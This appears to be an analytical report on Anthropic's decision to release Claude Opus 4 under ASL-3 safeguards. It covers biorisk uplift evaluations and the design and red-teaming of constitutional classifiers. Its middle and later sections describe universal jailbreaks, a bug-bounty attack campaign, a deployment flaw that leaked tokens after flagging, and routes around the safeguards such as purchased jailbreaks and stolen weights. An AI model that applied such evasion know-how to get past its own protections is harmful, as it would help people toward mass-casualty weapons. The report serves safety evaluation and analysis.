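# Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 with constitutional classifiers

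## Why Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards

On 22 May 2025, the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. When it released the model, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. It therefore released the model with a new set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, had the older ASL-2 protections.

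Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4 is that the model may be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the new safeguards reduce that danger to an acceptable level. The claim about danger is narrower than it sounds because of the company's own policy.

### The policy and its threshold

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before Opus 4 launched, matches levels of dangerous capability with sets of protections. The level at issue for Opus 4 was the "CBRN-3" threshold, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds,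 such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Any model that reaches it needs ASL-3 protections.

ASL-2 and ASL-3 each include deployment protections, which limit what users can get out of the model, and security protections, which guard the model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, could run it without safeguards. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand capable attackers who do not have a state behind them.

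ASL-3's deployment measures target jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer questions its safeguards should block. The main concern is the universal jailbreak, which gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Anthropic's main new defence is the constitutional classifier, a separate language model that monitors prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic also says it has more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and the company has begun to limit how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because the weights are large files, this limit would slow a theft and give the company time to notice it.

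Under the RSP, Anthropic can keep a model at ASL-2 only if it makes an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold. It must map the likely routes to misuse and run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the relevant skills. Testers must use versions without safety training, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do, and must forecast how much the model could improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic cannot make the case, it has to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A footnote allows for a long period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

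Under these rules, Anthropic may release a model even if it cannot rule out the danger, as long as it has put ASL-3 protections in place and checked that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4.

### What Anthropic did and did not claim

In its formal decision, Anthropic asserted only that it could not show Opus 4 to be safely below the threshold for stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold, and the ASL-3 protections were a precautionary and provisional step. Anthropic kept the option of removing or adjusting them if later tests cleared the model. TIME's exclusive on the launch opened by reporting that the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons, which a reader could take to mean that Opus 4 was over the threshold, near it, or not shown to be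 safely below it.

*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, by TIME's Perrigo, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, on a novice trying to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu: "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Kaplan said that where the company could not rule out the risk, it wanted to "bias towards caution", and added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He said the model was "close enough" to leave the question open. Anthropic gave this closeness as its reason for doubt, but its decision did not depend on proving it.

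Kaplan's argument for caution rests on the size of the possible harm. He told Perrigo that most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID killed millions. If unnecessary safeguards would block some questions and use extra computing, while too few safeguards could lead to a pandemic, it makes sense to act on a fairly small probability. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the decision depend on what Anthropic cannot rule out, and the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide that. Perrigo points out that no regulator checks their decision and that Anthropic would face no outside penalty for a breach.

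Anthropic had faced a similar concern three months earlier. In mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model could help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the testing team offered to work through the nights and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way. After almost a week of further tests, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late under ASL-2. In one small study at the time, Anthropic found that the model gave novices some help, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. The company warned then that its next models might need more protection, and it had the ASL-3 measures ready when Opus 4 arrived.

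### The evidence of May 2025

Much of the evidence on Opus 4 concerns "uplift", meaning how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other tools such as internet search. Anthropic measured uplift in a trial of bioweapons planning. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps such a project would need.

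The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was regraded on the same list. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

Before the trial, Anthropic decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result fell within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The arithmetic supports that judgment. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way on both groups' average scores. Moving only the control group's score across its margin, from 38% down to 12%, changes the uplift from about 1.7 times to more than five, a range that includes both thresholds. With so few people in each group, the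 trial could not have shown either that the risk was acceptable or that the model added significant risk.

The other tests also pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's bar for concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, done by the model as an agent | Under 50% rules the danger out, over 80% rules it in | 83% (best of five tries) |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% (within five tries) |
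| Virology troubleshooting questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet already was |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory protocol benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

Anthropic's score cutoffs informed its decisions about both models but did not settle them. On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the cutoff Anthropic had set for ruling the danger in. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considers the human grading of those questions unreliable. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, within the middle range that called for more evaluation, but Anthropic still judged it safely below the threshold.

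Anthropic also used red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Over three days, Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity questioned Anthropic's models, including versions without safety training, to see how much the models would help a weapons project. The staff reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but that it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

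All of this evidence is about biology, so the doubt that led to ASL-3 was in practice about pathogens. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and drew on government institutes for that risk. The US nuclear security agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level results.

### Whether the tests could bear the weight

Three weeks after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025), of the research institute Epoch AI, examined eight AI companies' tests for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They objected that outsiders could not see the grading list behind Anthropic's planning trial and so could not know what a score meant. They also found the fivefold threshold puzzling. The control group scored 25%, so fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no result could have reached the threshold for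 significant risk.

Ho and Berg's broader complaint is that failing a written biology test is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a pass is hard to interpret. Making a pathogen also takes manual skill that people learn by practice (often called tacit knowledge), as well as equipment and materials that are hard to get. None of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 involved a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing evaluations give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic "largely justified" in turning on ASL-3, since the same evaluations could not rule that out.

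These two judgements are compatible, and together they show how little the premise commits Anthropic to. As tests become less informative, it gets easier for Anthropic to say that it cannot rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and by 2025 the models were passing most of the quick tests. Good evidence of safety would count against the claim, but that evidence has to come from a laboratory. A critic cannot refute the claim by showing that the evidence of danger is weak.

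Anthropic addressed the sceptics' case in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). It placed the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the danger was. It argued that a model, unlike a website, can sort reliable information from bad and help with problems as they come up. It also disclosed a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many suppose. Anthropic accepted that a trial of eight people doing simple tasks cannot establish much either way. By then it was co-sponsoring a far larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,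 together with the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio.

### The larger laboratory study

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models. The models, which included Opus 4 and its rivals from Google and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The scientists who graded the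 samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each procedure, even where few people finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

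Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks, but few people in either group did. With so few successes, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are fair evidence that these models did not transform what an average novice could do in eight weeks, but they cannot rule out a moderate effect.

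It is harder to say how far this bears on the threshold. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because they were given a stocked laboratory and never had to join the steps into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, might be more determined, and could learn to use the models better than students with four hours of training; 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their figures as a worst-case estimate. The control group's results also weaken the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a defence, since five novices completed all three core tasks using only the internet. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) had already argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

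One of the study's senior authors, who works at the evaluation group METR, gave a personal interpretation of it in a piece METR published (METR, 2026). The study's result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The researcher argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because classifiers take months to develop and improve with use, and rigorous trials are slow. Four new frontier models appeared while this one was running. This argument defends Anthropic's timing better than the planning trial does, and it would hold even if Opus 4 had been harmless.

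### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

Anthropic appears never to have ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. Six days after the laboratory study came out, the company announced a new version of its RSP and looked back on how the old one had worked. Anthropic (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Because its models passed most of the quick tests, the company said, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It wrote that the wet-lab results "remain ambiguous", partly because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. It also admitted that this uncertainty had left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

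In September 2026, WDBO quoted an Anthropic report as saying that older models such as Opus 4 had been "well below" the point of meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. That threshold concerns skilled people, whereas the same report describes the safeguards on those models as aimed mostly at keeping novices from recreating known weapons. The passage includes no judgment on whether Opus 4 could have helped novices do that, so it doesn't settle whether the model needed the stronger safeguards. Anthropic did judge a later and much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to have "likely crossed" a nearly identical threshold for novices, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card.

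## How constitutional classifiers work and what the January 2025 paper showed

If Claude Opus 4 might help a novice make a weapon, the case for releasing it depends largely on whether novices can get past its safeguards. Anthropic published research on the model's main safeguard, constitutional classifiers, in January 2025, four months before the launch. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to train them and reports that people spent thousands of hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak.

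### What makes a jailbreak universal

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and extracts highly detailed, specific harmful information. Someone with a universal jailbreak is in effect using a model without safeguards.

The definition is based on what the researchers think a novice would need. In their view, a model gives significant uplift only if it meets three conditions. Its answers must be reliable, because novices usually cannot check scientific claims themselves. It must help with the vast majority of the separate questions the person needs guidance on. And it must give correct, specific detail rather than general knowledge. A single leaked answer does not meet the second condition, because the person still has to solve all the other steps.

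Sharma and colleagues present these conditions as a belief and offer no experimental support. The conditions fit the novice in Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold fairly well but a trained biologist less well, since someone who already knows most of the steps may need only a few answers. An attacker could combine several narrow jailbreaks, so the researchers also pooled each attacker's results.

Anthropic has not always defined "universal jailbreak" so strictly. When it opened the bounty programme behind this research in August 2024, it described universal jailbreaks in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* as exploits that consistently get past safeguards across a wide range of areas. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), requires only that a jailbreak work on a majority of the target questions in a field. Whether the threshold is "a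 majority" or "the vast majority" affects how the 2025 results look.

### From written rules to training examples

Jailbreaks kept getting past the models' refusal training. Sharma and colleagues had also tried training a model on successful attacks, but what it learned did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore put the defence in separate models, which they could update without retraining the chatbot.

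The method starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The published example, which covers chemical weapons, lists acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production as harmful. It lists school chemistry and the properties of household products as harmless, along with unrelated crimes such as phishing scams. A classifier trained on this list should allow a question about phishing because it is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

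Next, a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. They also add harmless questions and answers collected from contractors.

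The harmless examples strengthen the defence as well as making the system more convenient for users. Sharma and colleagues found that including the data from the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40%. This is because they decide how many false positives they can accept, then make the classifiers as strict as that limit allows. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the schoolwork it wrongly flags counts towards the limit, so it has to be set less strictly for everything else.

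The last source of examples is automated red teaming. A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones, including multi-turn attacks. The researchers keep an attack only if the answer it produces overlaps enough with what an unguarded model would have given, because training on attacks that failed this test made the classifiers worse. They balance the attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together make up less than 2% of the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used them in the system that people attacked but left them out of a later system that used less compute, because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the boundary.

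### Stopping an answer midway

The researchers train two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks whether the user's whole prompt is harmful. They also train it to block prompts designed to disguise the answer, since the output classifier receives only the answer and might not recognize a disguised one.

Chatbots show their answers as they produce them, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that if an output classifier can judge only finished text, the company must either hold the answer back until the check is done or show users unchecked text.

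Anthropic's output classifier avoids this choice by estimating, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When this score rises above a set threshold, the system stops the answer. The classifier can reuse its work on earlier tokens, so each new score takes little extra computation. A different design was more accurate in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but they chose this one because it made it simpler to check an answer as it appears. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, mistakenly describe constitutional classifiers as typically needing the complete answer.

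To train the output classifier, the researchers adjust it to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is:

loss = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

Here y is the correct label for the whole answer, 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless, and p_k is the classifier's estimate, after reading k tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, penalises the gap between the two. If the answer is harmful, the penalty is −log p_k, which is about 0.1 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1. Because the sum runs over every token, the total penalty is lower if the classifier recognises a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the standard penalty for failing to predict the next token of a text, the task language models are first trained on. It acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages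 the classifier from fitting its training examples too narrowly, and λ sets its weight.

The researchers change how they calculate p_k during training. It starts as the score at the current token and shifts gradually, over the first three-quarters of training, to the highest score so far. The highest score better matches real use because the system cannot undo a decision to stop, so one false alarm ruins a harmless answer however low the later scores would have been. The researchers do not start with the highest score because training would then correct only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

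This method's weakness is that every opening carries the label of the full answer it belongs to. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two answers that begin with the same harmless words, but only one later turns harmful. The standard penalty pulls the estimate up for one and down for the other, so it settles at 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Kavumba and colleagues note that copying a harmful answer's label to all its earlier words would mark even a first word like "The" as unsafe. A high threshold can prevent false stops at such points, but it may also delay stopping an answer that does turn harmful.

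Sharma and colleagues therefore checked whether their lower-compute system stopped answers soon enough. They took 10,000 answers that attacks had produced. When the output classifier flagged an answer, they cut it off where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model classified 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of the original 10,000, as already containing harmful information.

### The system that people attacked

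The paper's main results come from two systems, which differ in almost every respect that matters for a release.

| | Prototype | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People | Automatically generated prompts |
| Refusals of Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
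| Extra computation | High, with no figure given | 23.7% |

Anthropic tested the prototype with HackerOne through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. About 800 people applied and 405 were invited. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and less for partial success. The programme paid out $95,000 in total.

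The researchers estimated how many hours the attackers spent from usage logs, calibrated against the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is a conservative figure from the low end of that range, but Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

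To grade the answers, the researchers first put each forbidden question to a helpful-only model several times. A language model then made a rubric listing the technical details that those unguarded answers had in common. An attacker's answer earned a point for each detail it contained, and it passed if it scored at least half the unguarded answers' average. For one question with a 12-point rubric, unguarded answers averaged 9.2 points, so five points were enough to pass.

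Participants submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after Sharma and colleagues removed those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a later version. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions, and none passed on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful attacker answered six across all their reports.

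The result at full detail is less impressive than it sounds, because attackers were paid for answers at half detail and had no financial reason to go further. The result at half detail depends on the threshold used. Seven questions out of ten is a majority, though arguably not "the vast majority". In their later work, Cunningham and colleagues treat any attack that succeeds on more than five of eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability, and the best of the nine reports met or came close to that standard.

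Sharma and colleagues argue that the scores make the attackers look more successful than they were. When they read the top-scoring answers, they found that many had earned points for mentioning the expected details without giving usable instructions. They concluded that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. This conclusion is plausible and favours Anthropic, but it also means that the rubric did not reliably separate general knowledge from usable help. The researchers accept that it may have produced errors in both directions.

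One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a setup error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They attributed this to the deployment rather than the classifiers. That distinction is fair in a paper about classifiers, but it would not matter to an attacker, who faces the whole system.

Some conditions of the test helped the attackers. They knew how the system was built, and in most of the programme they could learn which of their answers had passed and try again. Someone trying to make a weapon would get no such feedback. The result may not extend to other attackers or other uses of the model, because the participants were only a sample and worked on preset questions in a chatbot. It also depended on the choice of questions, since successful reports ranged from four on the hardest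 to more than 30 on the easiest.

The classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than ordinary safety training did. Sharma and colleagues tested a random tenth of the prompts from the programme against different set-ups. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. An input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

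But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. A stricter system is harder to break, and one that refused everything would be perfectly secure. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledged that the prototype refused too much and cost too much to run.

### The system that was cheap enough to use

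For the second system, the researchers expanded the list of harmless subjects, used more varied training data and built the classifiers from the smaller Haiku model. They tested it on attacks assembled from known jailbreaks, new ones found inside the company and various ways of transforming text. These included a held-out set of 5,681 attacks using methods that had not been used to vary the training examples. Claude blocked 14% of the attacks without classifiers and more than 95% with them. Anthropic describes the same improvement as a drop in the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% across 10,000 generated prompts. No single method of transforming a prompt got the model to answer all ten test questions.

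This test was harder on the defence than the bounty in one respect, because an answer could count as harmful with a quarter of the detail an unguarded model would give, instead of half. But it was easier in other respects. Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, which may have improved the result a little. More importantly, the test used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a person who is blocked can work out why and try something else.

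The increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. It is also an average over all kinds of users, and a working chemist would notice the classifiers far more than the average user. In a set of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that better models would reduce the problem.

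Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 sampled conversations, rather than measuring it on a running system. For simplicity, they assumed that the output classifier checks each answer once, as a whole. The average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average output about 600, so nearly all of the estimated cost comes from the input classifier reading the prompt.

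The small increases in refusals and compute were therefore measured on one system, and the success against human attackers on another. Anthropic distinguished between the two in its announcement, where it said the updated version had achieved similar robustness "on synthetic evaluations". A later summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the 95%, 0.38% and 23.7% figures alongside a bug bounty as if they all described one system.

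The paper partly links the two. Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider subject matter and tested the resulting system with the sampled bounty prompts. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, and the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. This is the paper's best evidence that Anthropic could cut refusals sharply without losing protection. But the prompts came from people who had been attacking a different system, and the researchers caution that the results may not be fully representative. The 1.74% is also a better guide than the 0.38% to how often protecting a model like Opus 4 would block harmless requests, because the system with the lower figure covered only chemical weapons and Anthropic's main worry about Opus 4 was biological ones.

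The paper makes it plausible that a defence can be both robust and practical, but it does not show one with both qualities that had withstood human attackers. Its lead author, Mrinank Sharma, did not call the system bulletproof. In remarks quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, he said the point was how much effort a jailbreak would take, since enough effort "deters a lot of people". Only human attackers can measure that effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that when human attackers later tested a pair of input and output classifiers that needed little compute, they found four jailbreaks that passed on every target question at half detail.

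## What Anthropic counts as adequate protection

None of the classifiers tested before launch stopped every attack, and Anthropic never promised that they would. Its case for releasing Claude Opus 4 therefore depends on how much protection is enough. Anthropic answered that question in its redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) (the "Safeguards Report").

### The argument

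The argument has five premises:

1. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's weapons-related abilities.
2. Safeguards meet that requirement if Anthropic finds the likeliest ways AI could help people make and use such weapons, and puts "significant obstacles" in their way.
3. The likeliest way is for a novice to get dozens of answers over weeks or months through a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online.
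4. The classifiers, backed by monitoring and quick repairs, make this much harder.
5. A novice is unlikely to get the same sustained help by any other route.

If all five are true, the safeguards meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic can then release the model, provided the matching security measures are also in place.

Whether the protections are adequate depends largely on how Anthropic interprets "robust". It declined to set a numerical target because nobody has good real-world statistics on how often AI would help someone build a weapon. When Anthropic wrote the standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, so it interpreted its commitment as ending that situation.

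Anthropic acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly, as requiring safeguards that cover every path to harm or that work 100% of the time. It replies that the policy also requires plans for monitoring and repair, which implies that some defences will fail. It adds that the policy calls for "proportional" and "iterative" risk management, so it should not require measures whose burdens far outweigh their benefits. Both are good replies to someone who demands perfection, but a critic can accept them and still think "significant obstacles" is too weak, because the policy itself sets a stricter test.

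One of the ASL-3 standard's seven criteria is that red teaming must demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. A significant obstacle makes success harder but doesn't necessarily make it that unlikely. For example, a lock that takes an expert a week to pick is a significant obstacle, but whether burglars are highly unlikely to get in depends on how many try and how skilled they are.

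To conclude that the obstacles make misuse "highly unlikely", Anthropic needs to show that would-be weapon makers are worse at jailbreaking than its testers and cannot get a jailbreak from someone more skilled. Most are plausibly worse, although a novice in biology may be an expert with computers. The Safeguards Report lists red-teaming results under this criterion but does not separately argue that they satisfy it.

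### Seven routes to sustained help

Anthropic developed its picture of the attacker through work with Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and through a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently includes at least one bottleneck step. A novice would therefore have to ask the model for advice repeatedly.

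Several other measures support the classifiers. Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards, and outside contractors search forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic also pays people who report universal jailbreaks and retrains the classifiers on what they find. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company removes users who persistently try to jailbreak the model.

The Safeguards Report considers seven ways a novice might still get sustained help. Anthropic treats the first as the main threat and the other six as unlikely.

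| Route | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | These should rarely be available, because they are hard to find and Anthropic expects to notice and repair them |
| A universal jailbreak the attacker discovers | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other testers and people who post jailbreaks online |
| A private jailbreak from someone else, perhaps bought | Everyone who had it would need to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it adds a risk of detection |
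| A trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and watches for stolen access keys |
| Theft of the model's weights by the attacker | Security controls make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers |
| An unguarded copy made from weights someone else stole | The thief would also have to share the copy widely without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down |
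| Harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this |

Anthropic has good reason to think a black-market purchase unlikely, since several things would have to go right for the attacker. Its reasoning about harmless-looking questions is weaker, because Anthropic gives only the classifiers' purpose and no evidence that they achieve it. Six unlikely routes may also add up to a considerable risk, and Anthropic gives no probabilities from which a reader could estimate the total.

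Anthropic prioritizes public jailbreaks partly because many people could use them. Eight days before the launch, it amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the weapons threat involves large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which is more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. More users mean more chances that one succeeds. But Kaplan also acknowledged, in Perrigo's account, that a single bad actor could cause untold chaos, so the private routes matter even if few people can take them.

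### Why universality carries the argument

A simple calculation shows why Anthropic worries less about jailbreaks that work on only some questions. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps and a novice needs a detailed answer at each one. If the safeguards let a detailed answer through with probability 0.6, independently at each step, the chance of getting all ten is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

The 0.6 comes from the best attacker in the January 2025 study, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used it in a model that also gives credit for partial answers. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the chance of completing each step is:

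0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing ten steps is then 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, compared with 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for someone using an unguarded model. The safeguards therefore cut the chance of success about eightfold. The reduction grows with the number of steps, and Sharma and colleagues report that it reaches five orders of magnitude for a 50-step process. They describe the calculation as illustrative and think it overstates what attackers can do, partly because it uses only the best attacker's result.

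The 0.6% figure depends on the steps being independent. Suppose instead that the attacker has a 60% chance of finding one jailbreak that works on every question, and otherwise gets nothing. The chance of answering any single question is still 60%, but the chance of answering all ten is also 60%, about a hundred times higher. A system that leaks some answers can still stop a long project if each leak takes new work, but a universal jailbreak removes that protection.

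The independence assumption can fail in other ways too. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that novices could recover from some errors by asking further questions. With three independent tries at each step, the chance of a detailed answer rises from 60% to about 94%, and the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps rises from 0.6% to about 52%. But repeated attempts give Anthropic more opportunities to detect the user, so monitoring matters as well as the classifiers.

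It can help the defence if some questions are harder to get answered than others. The best attacker never got full detail on four of the ten questions. If a weapon required full detail on those four, that attacker would have no chance of success, even if the other six answers were easy to get. A safeguard would be enough if it reliably blocked one step that attackers could not avoid.

### What gets less protection

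Anthropic provisionally excluded from its main analysis any threat that does not involve weeks or months of contact with the model. It acknowledged that a novice might get a good plan from a model in a short time and then carry it out without AI. It replied that someone with months to work would gain far more from continuing advice. It added that the classifiers try to block short exchanges too, and that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. It conceded that it was harder to be sure of the protection when contact with the model is short.

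This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the evidence that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3. Participants in its bioweapons planning trial had at most two days to write their plans. If helping someone write a plan in that time counts as significant help, a jailbreak that works for one weekend could provide it.

The classifiers also covered fewer types of weapon than the standard does. Anthropic's launch announcement said they were trained on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, but a footnote in the longer report on its ASL-3 measures says they focused at first "exclusively on biological weapons" and that the company was considering adding some of the others. Anthropic therefore relied on the model's refusal training and its own older monitoring to guard against chemical weapons.

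Starting with biology was reasonable because that was where Anthropic had doubts, but the Safeguards Report assumes that the attacker wants the kind of weapon the classifiers cover. Anthropic considers other approaches less likely, though it admits it is uncertain, and says it does not read the standard as requiring strong assurance against them.

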